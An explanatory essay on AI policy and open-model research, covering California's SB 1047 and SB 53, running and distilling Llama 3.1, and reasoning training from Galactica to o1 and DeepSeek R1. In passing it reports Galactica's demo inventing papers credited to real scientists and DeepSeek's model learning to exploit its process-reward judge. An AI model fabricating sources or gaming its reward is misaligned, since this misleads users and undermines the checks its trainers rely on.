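Opposition to SB 1047 grew over the summer. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman of Meta wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Lambert argued in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* (2024) that the open-source community's campaign against the bill could be a turning point for AI regulation.

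Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July, less than four weeks after Ball and Lambert had discussed whether it would. Calvin told 80,000 Hours in August that the bill covered no existing model, including this one. The sponsors had also gained a concession for people who build on open weights. Under changes described in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties, and no agency could lower that figure. This protected hobbyists and start-ups but did little for a company such as Meta, which would still have had to consider what people fine-tuning its next model might do with it.

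Anthropic also obtained changes to the bill. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) reported that both houses passed the amended version at the end of August. Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. Ball had used the same phrase in the spring but meant something different by it. Newsom thought that smaller models in risky settings might need rules as well, while Ball thought that the model was usually the wrong thing to regulate.

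In a podcast released five days after the veto, Ball told Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) that one part of the approach, transparency about companies' safety plans, was a good idea. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around that idea and left out the liability for catastrophic harm. In Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, Ball gave it a 75 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of September 2025, and Newsom signed it on the 29th. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

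Ball supported SB 53, which was milder than SB 1047, but he had also changed his estimate of the technology after seeing what reasoning models could do. In 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the use of AI in bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously". He still held that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Earlier that year he had spent some months in the White House, where, according to 80,000 Hours, he was the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan.

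### What a free model cost

Raschka recorded his episode about six days after Llama 3.1 came out. He had taught machine learning in the statistics department at the University of Wisconsin–Madison before joining Lightning AI, a company that makes software for training models. There he maintained LitGPT, an open library that reimplements many language models in code that people can read and change. He had added the two smaller Llama 3.1 models to the library, and a colleague had added the largest.

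Raschka told Lambert that "everyone can use" the 405-billion-parameter model, but it was still expensive to run. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights alone take up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard machine for such work. Raschka's team therefore stored each parameter in 4 bits, which cut the weights to about 203 GB at some risk to accuracy, and ran the model on eight H100s. Four chips would have held the weights, so using eight left plenty of room for the model's working memory.

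He guessed that the server cost "more than a hundred bucks an hour". This was close to the list price at the largest cloud companies. Amazon charged about $98 an hour for eight H100s, while smaller providers charged roughly $2 to $4 per chip, or $16 to $32 for all eight. People who only wanted answers didn't need to rent a server. In August, thezvi, in *AI #78*, pointed readers to a company that offered the base version for $2 per million tokens. To match that price, someone renting Amazon's server would have had to process almost 14,000 tokens per second. Running the model privately made sense only for heavy users, or for those who needed to keep their data private or change the weights.

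People who used free weights also had to do work that a chatbot company does for its users. Models are trained on conversations in an exact format, the *chat template*, which uses special markers to show who is speaking. Even newlines are part of the format, and the model processes them like any other text. Raschka had just spent a weekend getting "garbage results" because he had stripped a newline from the template in one stage of training but not the other. Lambert recalled that his colleagues had left a newline out of a document in the last phase of pre-training for an early OLMo model. Anyone who fine-tuned that model then had to add a newline before the template, which most people would not know to do.

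Another fault, which is harder to spot, involves the *key–value cache*, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. If the program doesn't clear the cache between questions, traces of the previous conversation affect the next answer, which then looks "kind of correct" but a little strange. Raschka checked for this by asking simple questions, such as what llamas eat or what one plus two is, repeatedly and in mixed order, since a correct program should give sensible answers every time.

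He also started small in his teaching. In his book on building a language model from scratch, readers assemble the smallest version of GPT-2, with a little over 100 million parameters, and can train it in minutes on a MacBook Air. They then load pretrained weights, because full pre-training would occupy a GPU for a week or more. For his newsletter, *Ahead of AI*, he looked at far more papers than he read, a habit he had picked up as a volunteer moderator for arXiv, the site where most AI papers first appear. Authors liked to file their work under machine learning or AI whatever its subject, and he went through titles and abstracts to put it in the right category.

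### Two meanings of distillation

Raschka and Lambert both expected the largest Llama 3.1 model to be useful as a teacher for smaller models. Lambert was annoyed that "distillation" had acquired two meanings, and admitted that he had added to the confusion by co-writing the Zephyr paper, which used the word for training on another model's text.

The difference between the loose and the strict sense shows in the loss functions. If $q(v)$ is the probability that the student gives to token $v$, and the training text continues with token $y$, then ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the first expression below. Strict distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities, $p(v)$, and minimizes the second:

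$$-\log q(y) \qquad\qquad -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The student learns from the written answer only that "Canberra" comes next. A teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 6 per cent and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. Each token carries more information, so a small model can learn more from the same amount of text.

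According to Raschka, the licence for Llama 3 had barred people from using the model to improve other models, and the new licence for Llama 3.1 removed the ban. Meta required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Lambert proposed running the 405-billion-parameter model over a fine-tuning dataset once, saving its next-token probabilities and publishing the file. Others could then train their own models from the file without loading the large one. The difficulty is the file's size. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so at two bytes each, the probabilities for one position take 256,512 bytes, and a billion tokens of text would need about 257 TB. In practice, people keep only the most likely candidates. With the top 50, at two bytes for each probability and four for the token's identity, the same billion tokens take 300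 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. The model being trained also needs the same vocabulary as the large model, as the smaller Llamas had, or some way of matching one vocabulary to the other.

Lambert was telling colleagues at Ai2 to try this because it was "so obvious now". He predicted that within six months someone would release a breakthrough model fine-tuned on distilled data. In September, the start-up Arcee AI released an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on stored outputs of the 405-billion-parameter model, much as he had described, but it did not attract much attention. The breakthrough came about a week before his deadline, when DeepSeek published small models distilled from its reasoning model R1. These were trained on text that R1 generated, which is distillation in the loose sense that he disliked.

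Raschka's forecast was also good. Lambert had been surprised that Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models from the largest. Raschka suspected that the largest had finished training too late, and thought that Llama 4 might use distillation. That September, Meta trained the small Llama 3.2 models partly on the output probabilities of larger models, and it did the same with Llama 4 in 2025.

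### Experts, Meta and the Chinese labs

Raschka wondered whether *mixture-of-experts* models had been a fad. Many of the layers in such a model contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. Llama 3.1 405B was *dense*, meaning that it used every parameter for every token. Lambert disagreed that the design was a fad. He said that it made pre-training perhaps 40 per cent faster, and that open developers avoided it at large scale because the engineering was so difficult. He said that DeepSeek and the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, were already releasing mixture-of-experts models, and he expected Meta to follow.

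He was right about each point. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, about an eleventh of what the largest Llama used. All 671 billion still have to fit in memory, so this reduces computation but not memory use. Mixture-of-experts became the usual design for large open models, and Meta adopted it for Llama 4 in April 2025.

Lambert had thought another change would be harder for Meta. OpenAI and Google appeared to be using *early fusion*, in which a model trains on images, sound and text together from the start, while most open models added images at the end. Llama 4 also used early fusion. Meta had caught up on both designs in nine months, but developers found the models disappointing, and Meta had lost its lead among open models. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

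Ball had expected open models to fall further behind. When he returned to the podcast in March 2026 for *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said he regularly tried the Chinese models and felt the gap between them and the American frontier had widened. He was pessimistic about open models for the next five years and optimistic after that. Lambert also expected the gap to grow, but was puzzled that it was still so small when the leading American companies were spending perhaps ten times as much as the Chinese ones. Ball suggested that benchmarks might hide the difference, and that much everyday use, which he compared to a Google search, left little room for improvement. That December, Lambert reported that Chinese models lagged by four to six months, which doesn't look like the start of a collapse.

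A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which had designated the company a supply chain risk, prompted the conversation. Both men opposed the designation. Ball thought it would make open weights more attractive, because foreign governments already feared that Washington might switch off the American models their public services relied on. He called open weights an "insurance policy" against state control of AI and said he had held this view since he entered the field.

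Neither of them knew who would pay the premium. Lambert said that no company had ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make, and Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds might contribute. The practical problems Raschka had described also remained. Lambert's colleagues had tried to run simple experiments on the newly released Qwen 3.5 and found much of the software broken, and he said it usually took a few weeks to get a new open model working. He now worried less about weights than about the computing, tools and expertise needed to turn them into a useful assistant. A model with two trillion parameters might need $100,000 of computing a day.

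Later in 2026, Ball announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a team at the company to shape its policy on frontier AI.

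## August to December 2024: Ross Taylor and Finbarr Timbers on reasoning before and after o1

Ross Taylor, who had led the reasoning team at Meta, wanted to train models on whether their answers were correct. Preference training instead teaches them to give answers people like, which are sometimes wrong. Taylor's episode came out in August 2024, five weeks before OpenAI released o1. Reinforcement learning was popular again by December, when Lambert published *Interviewing Finbarr Timbers on the "We are So Back" Era*. Timbers had worked on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind.

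### Galactica

Taylor came to language models through Papers with Code, a website he founded in 2018 with Robert Stojnic, one of Wikipedia's original developers, to help people find the code behind research papers. They spent one December indexing every leaderboard they could, and the site soon had a million monthly users. Taylor told Lambert that everyone would "go crazy" if it went away. Meta, which had bought the site in 2019, closed it in July 2025.

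The founders' interest in organizing scientific knowledge led to Galactica, a language model for science that a team of seven or eight released in November 2022. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes models with up to 120 billion parameters, trained for about four passes over 106 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers. The team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to offer the model as a writing assistant that could supply citations on request.

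The team put special markers around every reference in the training text, with the cited paper's title between them. A user could then write a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model fill in a title. The largest model named the right paper for 52 per cent of machine learning methods and datasets, and for 69 per cent of concepts from other fields. It correctly restored 37 per cent of references missing from real papers, compared with 8 per cent for a search system tuned for the task.

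The public demo went much worse. Users found that it invented papers and attributed some of them to real scientists, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. It wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, said its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, which he considered dangerous. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article in The Conversation, reports that when asked about the academic fields its writers work in, Galactica used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong. The article argues that an explanation only an expert can check is useless to anyone who needs it. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days.

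Taylor thought the criticism was "obviously overblown". He blamed the invented citations on the demo's *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest token. The team had raised it to 0.7 to make the prose better. That would hurt titles badly, because a single wrong token spoils one. A model that gets each token right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 15-token title correctly less than half the time. But the setting can't be the whole explanation, since the largest model missed the original reference almost two times in three in the team's own tests. (Some of those misses may have been reasonable alternatives.)

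He had been harder on himself a year earlier, writing in a comment reproduced by Willison (2023) that an overstretched team had released a base model "without checks" and "should have known better". The demo did have a filter for offensive words, which drew complaints for blocking queries about racism and AIDS, but nothing checked whether the answers were true.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica had been a "low-key release" of a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the public that it would turn a line of text into a paper with references and formulas. The critics were right about that promise but less successful at forecasting, because two weeks later ChatGPT made things up just as fluently and still became enormously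 popular. Taylor credited ChatGPT's success to its chat interface, and thought the revolution could never have begun at a company with Meta's reputation at the time.

### Rewarding the right answer

Members of the Galactica team went on to lead post-training for Llama. Taylor recalled that in 2023 many senior people at Meta considered reinforcement learning a dead end and wanted to use only supervised fine-tuning. The Galactica veterans, "quite scarred by hallucinations", wanted to train models to recognize what they didn't know. He felt that Llama 2 had vindicated them, because much of its improvement in helpfulness and safety came from the reinforcement learning stage.

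He argued similarly that predicting the next token was the wrong goal for reasoning, because someone with a maths problem wants the right answer. One bad token among several hundred hardly affects the average prediction error, but it can ruin the solution unless the model goes back and corrects it.

Galactica already had a way of writing out intermediate steps. Its training data included about 21,500 problems with the working between a pair of "work" markers. The team generated many of these from templates, because people who write solutions online leave out the steps they do in their heads. On multiple-choice maths questions, using the markers raised the largest model's score from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent but slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest models tested. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, Galactica scored 16.6 per cent with the markers and 20.4 per cent with a prompt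 containing five worked examples, so the markers mattered less than the written steps, or *chain of thought*.

Taylor had once considered chain of thought a hack and hoped for networks that could compute for longer internally, but by 2024 he had largely changed his mind. People also use intermediate steps to work out an answer. If John has 100 apples, receives five and gives away 20, a person first calculates 105, then 85.

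A model trained to imitate worked examples still gets no feedback on which of its own steps were good. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers paid people to label individual steps and used the labels to train a *process reward model*. Lambert complained that such data was too hard to create, which was why the open community had none. Taylor's group instead explored Monte Carlo estimates, which need only the final answer.

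Suppose pencils cost £2 for a pack of three, and the question is how much 18 pencils and a £5 notebook cost. The answer is £17. To estimate the value of an unfinished solution, a program has the model complete it eight times and counts how often it reaches £17. The results might look like this:

| Solution so far | Correct completions | Estimated value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | – |
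| "18 pencils make 6 packs" | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| "6 packs cost 6 × 3 = £18" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

The drop in the last row shows where the solution went wrong. A human labeller would also find that mistake, but Taylor stressed that the two methods measure different things. The labeller judges whether a step is correct, while the estimate measures how likely this model is to succeed from there. A true but pointless step doesn't raise the estimate, and a mistake that the model usually catches lowers it only slightly. The estimates are also noisy and take a lot of compute. With eight samples per step, the standard error is about 0.18 when the true value is 0.5, and a ten-step solution needs 80 completions.

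Taylor had also been sceptical about models "marking their own homework" until an experiment at Meta changed his mind. The team sampled answers from a Llama 2 model and used them to train reward models built on different base models. The better the base model, the better the reward model judged answers, even though the training data was the same. He concluded that the base model already had the knowledge needed for judging. He gave no figures, but called the pattern very clear.

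### What 98 per cent means

Taylor saw the same hidden ability in Galactica's results on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. He recalled that the model solved about 48 per cent of them on one try, but that when the team sampled 100 answers to each problem, at least one was correct for 98 per cent of the problems (a measure called *pass@100*). He took this to mean that the model "already has knowledge about how to answer correctly" but was unreliable, so developers should invest in rewards that would bring out the right answers.

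The 98 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model gets right only 4 per cent of the time therefore has a 98 per cent chance of counting as solved after 100 tries. Guessing can also raise the score, because GSM8k's answers are numbers, often small ones. A program that picked at random from 50 plausible numbers, one of them correct, would have an 87 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries. The measure also doesn't assess the reasoning, and a user with 100 answers still has to work out which one to believe.

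The team had included GSM8k's 7,473 training problems in Galactica's pre-training, so the model had trained on questions of this kind. Still, random guessing can't explain 48 per cent on one try. Taylor was right that there was plenty to gain by making correct answers more frequent.

### o1 and exploration

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and said it had trained the model's reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school maths students, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, against 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the full chain of thought and published little about the method, so outsiders spent the autumn guessing how it worked.

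Timbers told Lambert that he could not see how anyone would get o1 without reinforcement learning. He defined reinforcement learning as "sequential decision-making under uncertainty" and thought its interesting problems involved exploration, in which a system has to discover things nobody has shown it. RLHF hardly qualified by that standard. He called it "RL inspired fine tuning" and said DPO could have produced something like ChatGPT. He thought o1 qualified because it was discovering knowledge beyond its dataset. Lambert was more cautious and wanted to see open replications first.

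Exploration was also central to Timbers's account of the field's history. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself with a tiny neural network. He thought it was remarkably close to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi in 2017. Progress was harder in video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft, where random moves almost never produce sensible play, so the program has few successes to learn from. Timbers said that humans could still beat OpenAI Five, the Dota system. This is a little unfair to the system, which beat the reigning world champions in 2019, though with a restricted choice of characters.

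He suggested that a language model could provide a reasonable starting strategy for such games. This also helps explain why reinforcement learning worked on reasoning. A pre-trained model already solves some problems some of the time, as Galactica did, so there are correct solutions to reward.

### Verifiable rewards at Ai2

Lambert had worked on a small version of this himself. In November 2024, Ai2 had released Tülu 3, whose last training stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using maths problems and checkable instructions like those in IFEval. Lambert said the idea came from John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on PPO and had by then moved to Anthropic. Schulman told the team to "just do RL on the outputs", and doing so improved their scores.

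Lambert said the team had fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with far too high a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), and its scores collapsed even on general knowledge. Reinforcement learning, mostly on maths, brought them back to normal. Maths problems could not have retaught the model general knowledge, so the fine-tuning had probably made that knowledge harder to retrieve without erasing it. Lambert didn't know whether more fine-tuning would have had the same effect as reinforcement learning.

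In the other story, the team left the training running for days. The maths scores held up, but the model got worse at other subjects. It also began to write that it should wait and check its work, much as o1 did. Lambert thought that OpenAI, with more than a year to experiment, had probably "found a vein to keep digging in". He guessed that scaling up would take about a million prompts with verified answers.

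### One chain or a tree

Many people suspected that o1 used *tree search*, in which a program tries several continuations at each step and explores the most promising ones further. Lambert doubted it because tree search would be expensive to serve to so many users. A single chain of reasoning needs one growing key–value cache, while a tree requires the server to keep switching between branches.

Timbers thought engineers could manage the branches in memory. He suspected that OpenAI had avoided a tree for the reason given in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, his former colleague in DeepMind's Edmonton office. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems that contain their designers' knowledge. Timbers said the point is to let the system discover things for itself, though people often reduce it to "make it bigger". People have to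 choose a tree's rules and settings, whereas a model that explores in its own text can learn how to search.

He also used "search" to mean any use of extra computing to improve an answer, including chain of thought. Lambert mostly meant tree search, so they disagreed less than it seemed.

DeepSeek's R1 paper settled the matter for one model in January 2025. The company trained its base model, V3, without supervised fine-tuning, by rewarding it for correct answers in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the AIME. Its answers grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps. But the answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added example answers and further stages of training to produce R1.

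The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer receives a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. The other answers provide the comparison that PPO gets from its value model.

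DeepSeek had also tried tree search and process rewards, and reported that both failed. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The company also found it hard to train a model to score unfinished answers. With process rewards, it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the judge. DeepSeek's success showed that a strong reasoning model doesn't need these methods, though one company's failures don't prove that they can't work. Taylor had been right about the objective, but developers did not have to trace the outcome back to individual steps.

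### More able or only more reliable

In GRPO, if all eight answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This suggests that reinforcement learning might only make a model better at things it can already do occasionally.

Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions solved more problems when given one try, but with enough tries, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. They concluded that current training mostly improved reliability and narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

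Two replies that year challenged this. Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, which removes lucky guesses, and found that the trained models did better at every number of tries. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model never solved, however often they sampled it.

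When Taylor returned for *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* (July 2025), Lambert described another reason for caution. He had worked on a study that trained Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards, and their maths scores still rose. The algorithm was strengthening behaviours the models already had, which happened to help on the test. Since much academic research used Qwen, some published gains may have had little to do with the methods researchers credited.

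The evidence fits a compromise in which short training runs mainly make a model more reliable, and longer, broader ones can add new abilities. But the distinction matters less for long tasks, where a small gain in reliability at each step can amount to a new ability for the user. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will succeed about 61 per cent of the time.

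### What the guests revised

By July 2025, Taylor thought o1 had been less mysterious than it seemed. He said it was "basically what we were both doing two years ago", with a very good base model and enough experiments to find a recipe that worked. This slightly overstates the similarity, since he had still been looking for ways to score individual steps. He had also become less enthusiastic about reinforcement learning for small models, where he said distillation was far more efficient. He recalled a Qwen paper in which reinforcement learning took 17 times as much computing as distillation, but the Qwen3 report gives about 18,000 GPU-hours against 1,800, or ten times as much.

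Timbers joined Ai2 after his first interview. In June 2026, when he was about to leave and Lambert had just left, they recorded *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* for Interconnects. Timbers now wondered whether preference tuning was undervalued. Most leading developers had dropped DPO, but Nvidia had reported large gains from an old-fashioned RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super, and he suspected that fashion had influenced some of the changes in post-training.

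Developers had also found that training one model on maths, coding and agent tasks together eventually improved some skills at the expense of others. Many now trained a specialist model for each subject. A general model then wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplied its probabilities for every token. This gave the detailed feedback that Taylor had wanted in 2024, though it came from a teacher model instead of from sampled outcomes. Training specialists separately also let teams work in parallel. Timbers had seen at DeepMind how much coordination mattered. He said a programme manager with a checklist was among the most valuable people on a project to build an AlphaZero that could play poker.

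In August 2024 Taylor forecast that progress would follow an S-curve, levelling off until researchers did "something completely different". He was partly right, because scaling up base models alone had begun to disappoint. In 2025 he agreed that GPT-4.5, a very large model without o1's kind of reasoning, showed what the field would have looked like without such reasoning. But o1 introduced a new approach five weeks after his forecast, and overall progress had not levelled off by December 2026.

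He remained sceptical of a rapid takeoff and argued that science depends on instruments as well as intelligence. Without the telescope, he said, there would have been no Kepler. Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements, though these also depended on the best instruments of their day. The argument applies much less to mathematics, where AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in 2026.

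Taylor had also proposed a test of creativity that he lacked the computing power to run. Someone would train a model only on texts written up to 1905, then see what it took for it to come up with special relativity or explain the photoelectric effect. In December 2025, Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a set of historical models trained on 80 billion tokens each. The earliest has a cutoff of 1913, too late for Taylor's examples but two years before Einstein completed general relativity. The models have only four billion parameters, so failure wouldn't prove much. Success would also be hard to interpret, because a later editor's note in the training text or a modern questioner's prompt could give away the answer.

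Taylor saw better evidence of creativity in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It gives a language model an existing program and its score, prompts the model to change the program, tests the new version and stores it for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. But AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores each attempt automatically, and nobody in 1905 could have written one for a theory of space and time.
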